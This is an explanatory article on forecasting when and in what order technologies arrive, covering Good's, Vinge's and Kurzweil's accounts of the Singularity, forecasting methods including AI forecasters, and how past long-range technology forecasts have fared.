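# Forecasting which technologies arrive first, and whether the Singularity can be forecast

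## What are arrival order and the Singularity?

Technology forecasting predicts what machines and methods people will have, and when. Governments use these forecasts to plan research, and companies use them to time their products. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that he began modelling technology trends in the 1970s because he had decided that most inventions fail because of bad timing, even when they work in the laboratory.

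The Singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot go on as before. People who expect it usually think machines more intelligent than humans will cause it, and some have predicted the year it will happen.

### When has a technology arrived?

Here, a technology's arrival means the date it meets a stated test. The usual tests are a first working demonstration, practical use (someone relies on it or pays for it), and wide use. Many years can separate these dates.

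Alexander Bain, a Scottish clockmaker, patented an early form of fax machine in 1843 that sent images along a telegraph wire. Frederick Bakewell demonstrated a working device at the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, and Giovanni Caselli's version began carrying paid messages between Paris and Lyon in 1865. For the next century the users were mostly specialists, such as newspapers sending photographs. Ordinary offices adopted the fax machine in large numbers only in the 1980s, which is when most people would say it arrived.

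An arrival order is the sequence in which a set of technologies arrive, whatever the dates. It means little until someone fixes the test for arrival, preferably the same test for every technology on the list. For example, the fax was demonstrated 25 years before Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated his telephone in 1876, and it was in paid use about a decade before the telephone. But the telephone came into wide use first, since it was an ordinary household object in the United States decades before fax machines became common in offices. Either technology can be correctly placed first, depending on the test.

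Even "wide use" has to be defined by the share of people who use a technology. Kurzweil defines mass adoption as use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries, and by that measure he says the World Wide Web went from inception to mass adoption within a decade. If the threshold were half the world's population, the Web would have arrived much later.

A forecaster can predict when technologies will arrive, in what order, or whether they will arrive at all, and these claims are easy to confuse. Suppose someone predicts technology A for 2030 and technology B for 2035. If they arrive in 2045 and 2050, the order is right but both dates are off by fifteen years. If A arrives in 2036 and B in 2034, the dates are off by only six years and one year, but the order is wrong. A forecaster might also do well on dates and order for the technologies that arrive, while predicting several others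 that never do.

All of these claims appear in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a short paper that is also the best-known statement of the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, wrote it for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He gave a date range for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He also thought that self-aware machines would come only after hardware substantially more powerful than the human brain, because the software would probably take many false starts. This claim about order could turn out right even if greater-than-human intelligence has not been created by 2030.

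Then he allowed that the event might never happen. In that case, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have some very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". His uncertainty came from a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, where participants disagreed about how far computers were from the brain's power. A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of it. Most expected computers to match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than those computers.

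### Three senses of one word

The word "singularity" predates the paper. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form.

The whole remark is one sentence in a long obituary, in the words of von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam. It gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention intelligent machines. It comes right after von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. Kurzweil prints the remark as a quotation from von Neumann, while Vinge more carefully calls it a paraphrase. Vinge adds that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

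Later writers supplied mechanisms that differed from one another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, which the discussion forum LessWrong describes in its *Singularity* entry: I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's event horizon and Kurzweil's accelerating change.

In a 1965 article that both Vinge and Kurzweil quote, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided, Good added, that it was docile enough to tell them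 how to keep it under control.

This describes a process with a beginning. If it happened, design records would show machines designing their successors, with each generation more capable than the last and shorter intervals between generations. One could, at least in principle, date each generation. The starting point is less clear than Good's definition makes it seem. The process needs a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but that machine might still be worse than people at many other things. Someone who waits for a machine that meets the full definition could miss the start.

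Vinge accepted Good's loop but thought that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He added the idea of a prediction horizon: people cannot foresee events shaped by minds greater than their own. Science-fiction writers met this limit early, he wrote, because their work required careful extrapolation and they increasingly found "an opaque wall across the future". In this sense the Singularity is a limit on what a particular observer can know, and no instrument would detect it. People would instead notice that their forecasts no longer worked for anything the greater minds controlled.

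Vinge listed some signs that the Singularity was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. When he began writing, an idea could take decades to reach the general culture. By 1993 the lead time felt to him more like eighteen months, though he conceded that he might simply be losing his imagination with age. He expected the Singularity to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off. He described the world a month or two afterwards only by analogy with the rise of humankind among the animals.

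Vinge's horizon prevents us from predicting what happens after greater-than-human minds arrive. Its definition doesn't rule out predicting when they will arrive, and Vinge saw no difficulty in giving a date.

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He predicts it by extending growth curves. He illustrates the mathematical meaning of the word with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, but he expects technology's growth rates to stay finite. He thinks they will seem infinite, and history will seem to break, only to people who have not enhanced their minds by merging with machines and so cannot keep up.

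An observer would see the gaps between major innovations keep shortening and the price-performance of computing keep doubling, until no unaided person could follow what was happening. Such a period has no clear boundary. In an invented dialogue in Kurzweil's book, a character asks how she will know that the Singularity is coming. The character representing Kurzweil jokingly tells her to look for a million e-mails in her in-box, and the chapter offers no more definite test.

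Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, argues that all careful accounts of the Singularity involve acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level). Good's and Vinge's accounts fit this description well enough. Kurzweil's fits only if "discontinuity" means what feels like a turning point to those living through it, since he insists that the curve itself has no rupture. Eden also recalls that when his group took up the subject in 2009, they found no agreement even on whether the Singularity was an event or a period.

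The differences matter because the Singularity could happen in one sense but not the others. Computing could double in power every year for decades with people designing every chip, which would fit Kurzweil's curves without producing Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge did not count such a future as a Singularity. He wrote that without superhuman minds, there would be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Writers also disagree about what anyone can say in advance. Kurzweil finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the horizon, and he describes life beyond it at length.

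### The published dates

Good's forecasts came first, and the dates he gave have passed. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, quotes an early version of his argument. It holds that people who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably, at many times the expense, build one with that of a baby. For only a small percentage more, they could build a "baby Newton", which they could educate and set to designing its own successor. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost roughly half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten. By 1965 he had become more cautious and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. This forecast is hard to refute outright because it allowed for the machine not appearing by then, but the machine's absence still counts against the reasoning behind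 it.

Vinge's window, 2005 to 2030, is still open. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for thirty years, and Vinge did not want a deadline that kept moving back. He put no probability on being wrong, so "I'll be surprised" could mean one chance in five or one in fifty.

Kurzweil gives dates for two different events. The earlier date, 2029, is for human-level AI, which many people now call AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work). In his 2005 book, he predicts that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In that test, a judge converses in text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil treats a pass as a sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. Anyone who doubts that will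 date AGI's arrival differently, much as with the fax.

His later date, 2045, is for the Singularity itself. When the radio programme Science Friday interviewed him about his 2024 book, he said that machines would probably pass the Turing test before 2029 but that he was "sticking with" 2045. He most recently restated the date in October 2025. According to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he defined "the singularity" as people fully merging with AI and expanding their intelligence a millionfold, which he said would happen by 2045. His definition has shifted somewhat since 2005, when he spoke first of the pace of change rather than of a merger and how much it would expand intelligence.

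Kurzweil's two dates are sixteen years apart. Vinge expected a much shorter gap. He thought that soon after a machine could match a human, people would be able to build a more intelligent one, and that the human era would end soon after that. Two people could therefore agree on the year of AGI and still disagree by more than a decade about the Singularity if one follows Vinge and the other Kurzweil.

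### Has it already happened?

Since 2025, some prominent people have stopped treating the Singularity as a forecast. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), chief executive of the leading AI company OpenAI, declared that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. By July 2026 he was claiming that the Singularity had come, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In the essay, at least, he is very unlikely to have meant Vinge's horizon, because he went on to predict AI systems with novel insights for 2026, robots doing real-world tasks for 2027 and much about the 2030s. He also remarked that everything so far is "much less weird" than one might expect.

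People disagree about whether the Singularity has begun. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), a speech he had given to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He thinks it evident that the world is in the early stages of the Singularity. On the same day, 19 October, the economist John Quiggin took the opposite view in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. Such disputes may be partly about what the word means, but they need not be entirely about that. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported on two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed on whether the world had met it.

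Forecasts of when technologies will arrive tend to consider each technology separately. They leave out how technologies affect one another, inventions that nobody has conceived yet, and the money, demand and politics that help decide what people build. Whatever the verdict on 2026, the question remains whether these gaps make the Singularity impossible to forecast or only rule out some of the methods people have tried.

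## How are forecasts of arrival order built?

Forecasters usually predict the order in which technologies will arrive by dating each one separately and then sorting the dates. To estimate the dates, they extend past trends, poll experts, work out what a technology needs before it can exist, or run contests in which people, and now AI systems, try to give the most accurate probabilities.

### Trend extrapolation

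A trend extrapolation starts from a record of how some measure of a technology, usually its cost, has changed over time. The forecaster estimates the rate of improvement, assumes it will continue, and chooses the level that counts as arrival, such as the price at which the technology becomes cheaper than what people use now. The forecast date is when the extended trend reaches that level.

The best-known trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers later found steady exponential improvement in many other technologies, mostly at much slower rates, and they now use the name for the general pattern:

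p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the cost after t years and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. A cost that falls 10% a year halves about every seven years.

Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft production, uses experience in place of time. The cost of a unit falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles:

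p(x) = p(1) × x^ω

Here x is cumulative production and ω is a negative number. If ω is about −0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

Moore's law relates cost to time and Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, yet they tend to give nearly the same forecasts. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain why in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using data on 51 products and technologies. For most of them, cumulative production grew at a fairly steady exponential rate, so it doubled at regular intervals. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11% a year, and both laws describe the same curve. In symbols, μ = ωr, where r is the growth rate of cumulative production.

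The forecasts differ once production speeds up or slows down. If a subsidy made cumulative production double every year, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall in cost each year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%. Wright's law is therefore better for predicting what would happen if people built more of something, provided that production causes the fall in cost. The causation may partly run the other way, since lower prices raise demand and so production. Lafond and colleagues also tested Wright's law as if the forecaster already knew future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

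*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested how far ahead such a trend can be trusted. Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. At each point in the past, they estimated the trend from the previous six years of data and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

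Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by its average rate plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. Forecasts then go wrong for two reasons. The shocks pile up, and the forecaster has estimated the average rate from a short record, so any mistake in the slope grows with distance. The expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term in the bracket comes from the shocks and the second from the mistaken slope. With m = 5, the bracket equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. These are squared errors, so the typical error is about five times larger at ten years than at one, and about nine times larger at twenty. A longer record helps with the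 slope: with 33 yearly changes, the figure for twenty years falls from 100 to 32. But no amount of past data removes the future shocks.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted. A technology's good and bad years tended to come in streaks. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for these streaks, the expected squared error roughly doubled and the model fitted well. At the longest horizons, progress was also slightly slower than forecast, though there was little data.

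They then applied the model to solar panels. In 2013 prices, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, and since 1980 the cost had fallen by about 10% a year. The model gave a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The same model can estimate the chance that one technology will outperform another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and whose cost, like coal's, had no trend up or down. They subtracted one forecast of log cost from the other. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with a mean equal to the difference between their means and a variance equal to the sum of their variances. The chance that solar is cheaper is the share of that distribution on the side of zero where solar costs less.

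At 10% a year, solar's cost takes about eleven years to fall by a factor of three, so its chance of being cheaper reached 50% in 2024. After that the chance rises slowly, because the uncertainty keeps growing along with solar's expected lead. Twenty years after the start, the formula gives about 78%, even if the rival's cost never fluctuates. This is the chance that solar is cheaper on a given date. It can't be used to date when solar first became cheaper, because two fluctuating costs can cross several times.

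Extrapolation also works only if the forces behind a trend persist, as the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns in its survey of forecasting methods. It requires a record of past performance too, which does not exist for a technology nobody has built.

### Delphi surveys

When forecasters have no historical record to extrapolate from, they can ask experts. But in an open meeting, a forceful member can sway the others, and people drift towards the prevailing view. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to avoid these problems.

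In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in two or more rounds. The organisers might ask for the year in which each technology on a list will come into practical use. The experts answer separately and give their reasons. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts may change their answers. According to the National Research Council, the rounds continue until the panel agrees, the answers stop changing, or the panel has completed a set number of rounds.

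Organisers usually summarise a panel's answers with a median and quartiles. Suppose seven experts answer 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2050 and "never". The median is the middle answer, 2035, and the quartiles, 2030 and 2050, mark off roughly the middle half of the panel. The organisers can't calculate an average because "never" is not a number, but a median only requires them to rank the answers.

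The range between the quartiles usually narrows from round to round, which means the experts disagree less. Each expert may still be as unsure as before. If all seven had answered "2035, give or take twenty years", both quartiles would be 2035. Some researchers object that the push for consensus suppresses valuable information from dissenters.

Sorting technologies by their median forecast dates can produce an order that most of the panel rejects. Suppose one expert expects technology A in 2030 and technology B in 2040, a second expects A in 2041 and B in 2060, and a third expects A in 2050 and B in 2025. Two of the three expect A to come first, but the median is 2041 for A and 2040 for B, so B ranks first. Organisers can avoid this by also asking each expert which technology will come first.

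### Prerequisite analysis

In a prerequisite analysis, the forecaster lists everything a technology needs, estimates when each component will be ready, and takes the latest date, since the technology cannot arrive before its last component. This shows the reasoning behind the forecast, whereas an expert who names a year may not be able to explain how they chose it.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, used this method for a technology that nobody was close to building. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer copy of a particular brain. It would require scanning the brain, translating the scans into a software model, and running the model on a powerful enough computer. Sandberg and Bostrom split these three capabilities into about twenty components. Scanning, for example, requires preserving brain tissue without losing its fine structure and imaging the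 whole brain in a reasonable time. Translation requires software that can trace each neuron across images of brain slices, find the connections between neurons, and estimate how those connections behave.

Sandberg and Bostrom then set out eleven levels of detail that a copy of a brain might need, from a rough model of brain regions down to quantum physics. The experts at their 2007 workshop mostly expected that a copy would need a level between 4 and 6. A level 5 model would divide the brain's neurons into about 10^15 small compartments. At a thousand operations per compartment per step and ten thousand steps a second, it would need 10^22 operations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom extended past trends in computer hardware to find the first year in which $1 million would buy that much computing. For processing, they used two trends, one from supercomputers and a slower one from ordinary commercial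 machines.

| Level of detail | Enough memory | Enough processing (supercomputer trend) | Enough processing (ordinary computer trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: networks of simplified neurons | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: electrical behaviour within each neuron | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: the chemistry of each neuron as well | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |

Sufficient processing power mostly arrives later than sufficient memory, so it sets the date for the hardware. That date depends heavily on the assumptions. Going from level 4 to level 6 adds 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the other. Switching trends moves the date by 23 to 43 years, depending on the level. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million would bring the date forward by about 11 or 19 years, depending on the trend. Their rough conclusion was that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed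 enough.

All the dates in the table are for computers, because computers have a long record to extrapolate from. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the components specific to brain emulation, such as software that identifies cell types automatically, were the hardest to forecast, because few researchers worked on them and there was little commercial demand. Any of these components could arrive last, so the table gives the earliest possible years rather than the likely ones.

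Which component comes last also affects how much warning people would get. If computing power is the bottleneck, researchers would emulate more and more complex animals over the years, and society could see a human emulation coming. If the bottleneck is interpreting the scans, enough computing power would already exist when a breakthrough came, and researchers could move from simple brains to human ones quite suddenly.

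When a technology needs several components, using the latest of their median dates as its forecast gives a date that is too early. Suppose it needs three components, each with an even chance of being ready by 2040. If their dates are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. If each date is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of eight years, the median date for the whole technology is about 2047. The delay would be longer with twenty such components, and shorter if the components tended to be early or late together.

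This method can also determine part of the order of arrival without giving dates. If emulation requires software that can identify synapses, that software must come first. That requirement holds only if there is no other route to emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom allowed that molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that build objects atom by atom) could provide quite different ways to scan a brain.

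### Tournaments, markets and AI forecasters

Tournaments and markets score their forecasters, which the other methods don't require. The organisers of a forecasting tournament write a question with an exact test and a deadline, such as whether a company will sell a certain device before 2030. Forecasters each give a probability and can change it as news comes in. After the deadline, the organisers score them, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Over many questions, forecasters do best by giving the probabilities they actually believe.

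In a prediction market, traders instead buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. A price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance that it will.

Organisers can build a distribution of possible arrival dates by asking the same question with several deadlines. They can also get the order without sorting dates, by asking directly whether technology A will arrive before technology B. This lets forecasters account for any links between the two.

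Since 2025, AI systems have become serious competitors. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) (superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) describes the usual design, in which a program guides a leading general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through a long research process. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the steps that work best. The system searches for information repeatedly, basing each search on what it has already found. It forecasts the question several times, preferably with different models, and combines the answers. Finally, it adjusts the probability if its past forecasts have been consistently overconfident or underconfident. In the autumn 2025 tournament, winning systems called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the rest.

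In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people on questions about real events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, the Cassi system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

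Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The company pointed out that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with old results. The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids this weakness because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same season. On its scale, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won, the best AI team scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reported a score of −1.25 for spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported −0.26 for the summer, a gap much too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual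 AI system. Despite their different flaws, both comparisons indicate that the best AI systems now forecast short-range questions about as well as the best people.

Forecasts of arrival order often look decades ahead, and neither comparison covers forecasts that long. All 297 scored questions in Metaculus' spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026. Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 until then, so these systems' skill at long-range forecasting is unproven, as is that of human superforecasters.

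Forecasts of arrival order have two other weak points. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Working out an order often requires answering such questions, for example when B would arrive if A arrived by 2030. Alexander also writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and it did. Repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance than a single miss like this one, though Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

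Low cost may be the main advantage of using AI to forecast arrival order. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The top systems in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question. Ten technologies make 45 pairs, so for about $63 an AI system could estimate which technology in each pair will arrive first.

### How dates become an order

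Suppose the arrival dates of two technologies are normally distributed. Technology A has a median of 2035 and a standard deviation of 8 years, and technology B has a median of 2040 and a standard deviation of 6 years. The chance that A comes first is the probability that B's date minus A's is positive.

The gap has a mean of 5 years. If the dates are independent, the variance of the gap is 64 + 36 = 100 and its standard deviation is 10 years. The mean is half a standard deviation above zero, so 69% of the normal distribution lies above zero. A therefore has a 69% chance of coming first, and B has a 31% chance even though A's median is five years earlier.

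In practice, dates are seldom independent. If both technologies need cheaper chips, slow progress in chips will delay them both. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the gap is

64 + 36 − (2 × 0.6 × 8 × 6) = 42.4

so its standard deviation falls to about 6.5 years, and A's chance of coming first rises to about 0.78. Each date is exactly as uncertain as before, but delays that hit both technologies largely cancel when the forecaster compares them. An order can therefore be easier to predict than the dates. If the technologies compete for the same money, progress on one may delay the other. With a correlation of −0.6, A's chance drops to about 0.65. (A correlation covers only the tendency to be early or late together, whereas cross-impact analysis asks how one technology's arrival changes the probability of another's.)

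Longer lists are much harder to get right. Ten technologies can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders (10 × 9 × … × 1). Suppose each of the nine neighbouring pairs in a forecaster's list has a 70% chance of being in the right order. If the pairs were independent, the whole list would have about a 4% chance (0.7⁹) of being right.

Even 4% is too high if the ten dates are independent and normally distributed, because neighbouring pairs share a technology. If the predicted order is A, B, C and B arrives late, A is more likely to come before B, but B is less likely to come before C. For example, if three technologies have independent, identically distributed arrival dates, all six possible orders are equally likely, so each has a one in six chance. Multiplying the one in two chances for the two neighbouring pairs would instead give one in four.

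The forecaster's list may still be the most probable of the 3,628,800 possible orders, and it may be quite reliable about technologies that are far apart on it. If the ten dates are independent, evenly spaced and equally uncertain, and each pair of neighbours has a 70% chance of being in the right order, the chance rises to about 85% for technologies two places apart and 94% for those three places apart, and the first technology will almost certainly arrive before the tenth.

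A list sorted by median date doesn't show how far apart the medians are, how wide the distributions are, or whether the dates are correlated. It also leaves out the chance that a technology never arrives. Suppose technology C has a 55% chance of arriving within ten years and otherwise never will, while D is certain to arrive in about twenty. C's median date falls within the ten years, so C goes above D, and the list doesn't show the 45% chance that D arrives and C never does.

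A forecaster can keep this information by simulating the arrivals. In each of thousands of runs, a computer draws a date for every technology, with correlations between the dates and "never" as a possible result, and sorts the technologies by date. The forecaster then counts how often each technology comes before each of the others and publishes these frequencies as a table of probabilities instead of a single list. The table can be no better than the distributions and correlations used to build it, and for technologies nobody has built, those come mostly from expert judgement.

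## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Researchers have checked a few large collections of forecasts made twenty or thirty years ahead, and in the main studies between 45% and 76% came true. But those researchers checked only whether a technology had arrived by a deadline. A team that checked whether technologies had arrived near their predicted dates found far fewer successes.

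### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts judged the list after the century ended.

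The experts worked independently and marked each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 meant a good one that had come true. A 3 meant the prediction might still come true, a 4 meant it was wrong, and a 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% met that standard.

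The highest-rated forecasts were for cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and various uses of lasers. The lowest-rated were for human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap ground-based defences against ballistic missiles.

The pass mark was strict, and a more lenient one would have produced a higher score from the same ratings. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 4, the average was 2.25 and the forecast failed. The judges also differed greatly over how many of the innovations had happened, and disagreed most about loosely worded ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

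Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine broad fields, such as defence, materials and health. About 80% of those in computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than about half. The economist John Kay took a similar view of the list, arguing that Kahn and Wiener had expected far too much change in most of life, and that electronics was the only area where extending the trends of the 1960s would have underestimated change. The two findings are compatible because a forecast that a technology will arrive by 2000 counts as right even if it arrives in 1975.

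Kahn and Wiener seem to have been much too confident. They wrote that for every item on the list one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This might mean only that they gave 90 to 95 of the innovations a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each. Muehlhauser thinks they had higher probabilities in mind, because they described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means between 17% and 83% likely. They must therefore have thought anything on the main list was more than 83% likely, so they should have expected at least 83 successes.

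For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions are usually right 70% to 80% of the time. Some futurists have done far worse than Kahn and Wiener. Dan Luu, a programmer who scored the predictions of several futurists, put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%.

### Military technology for 2020

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, then the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much better result for military forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected predictions for about 2020 from works written in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel about a future war. They left out purely naval and air technologies, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and anything too vague to judge, which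 left 81 forecasts.

Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each judged only the forecasts within their expertise, and every forecast received at least four scores. Where the scores differed, Kott and Perconti generally used the prevailing one, giving extra weight to the scientists who knew the field best. A forecast counted as entirely true only if the system had passed its final tests, gone on sale or entered at least experimental use somewhere in the world. Kott and Perconti didn't require wide use, because armies often put off buying a new weapon until they need it.

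The average mark was 0.76. By a looser measure, 66 of the 81 forecasts (81%) were at least half true. By the loosest, 72 (89%) pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising. A forecast can pass that last test even if the technology never works, as long as researchers keep making progress and receiving funding. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), which the same two men wrote for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

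As with Kahn and Wiener's list, the forecasts about information did best. The 38 forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyberwarfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time, or about 3.5% of the time if forecasts rated exactly half true count as failures. Both percentages assume that the forecasts were independent, but they weren't, because several of the information forecasts describe versions of one idea, a shared digital picture of the battlefield, and were likely to succeed or fail together.

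Some of the failures were unavoidable because some forecasts contradicted each other. The category with the lowest average score, 0.50, was weapons fired at targets in direct view. One of its nine forecasts was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. Two more contradicted each other in the same way about electromagnetic guns, so at most seven of the nine could have been entirely true.

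Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. They gave the same mark to someone who wrote that a technology might be possible if research went well as to someone who was certain. This marks cautious forecasters too harshly when the technology fails to appear and too generously when it does, and it makes it impossible to check whether their confidence was justified. The marking was also finished by 2018, two years before the forecasts' deadline, so a few technologies that arrived after the marking may have counted as failures.

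A list's overall score depends heavily on its mix of technologies. Nearly half of the military forecasts were about information. If only one in ten had been, and accuracy within each group had stayed the same, the average score would have been about 0.67.

Albright thinks computing was easier to forecast because its trends were already visible in 1967. Capabilities were rising steadily and costs were falling. The lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the trends going. Kott and Perconti called the reasons for the gap they found "far from obvious", and the pattern is better established than any explanation of it. Forecasts of the Singularity depend both on computing power, which belongs to the field with the best record, and on molecular nanotechnology and brain scanning, which are more like the physical technologies that forecasters have often got wrong.

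### Japan's Delphi surveys

Kahn and Wiener gave all 100 innovations the same deadline, and most of the military forecasters also used a single deadline, so their lists contain almost no predictions about which technologies would arrive first. Japan's Delphi surveys do contain such predictions, because the experts estimate a separate year for each topic.

Japan has run these surveys about every five years since 1971, each looking roughly thirty years ahead. The topics range from an HIV vaccine to better traffic control. Twelve panels of experts reviewed the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys and judged that about 70% had come true at least in part by the end of 2009 (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

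Most of that 70% was partial. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the verdicts that panels reached roughly twenty years after each survey:

| Survey published | Verdict reached | Fully true | Partly true | Not true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
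| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
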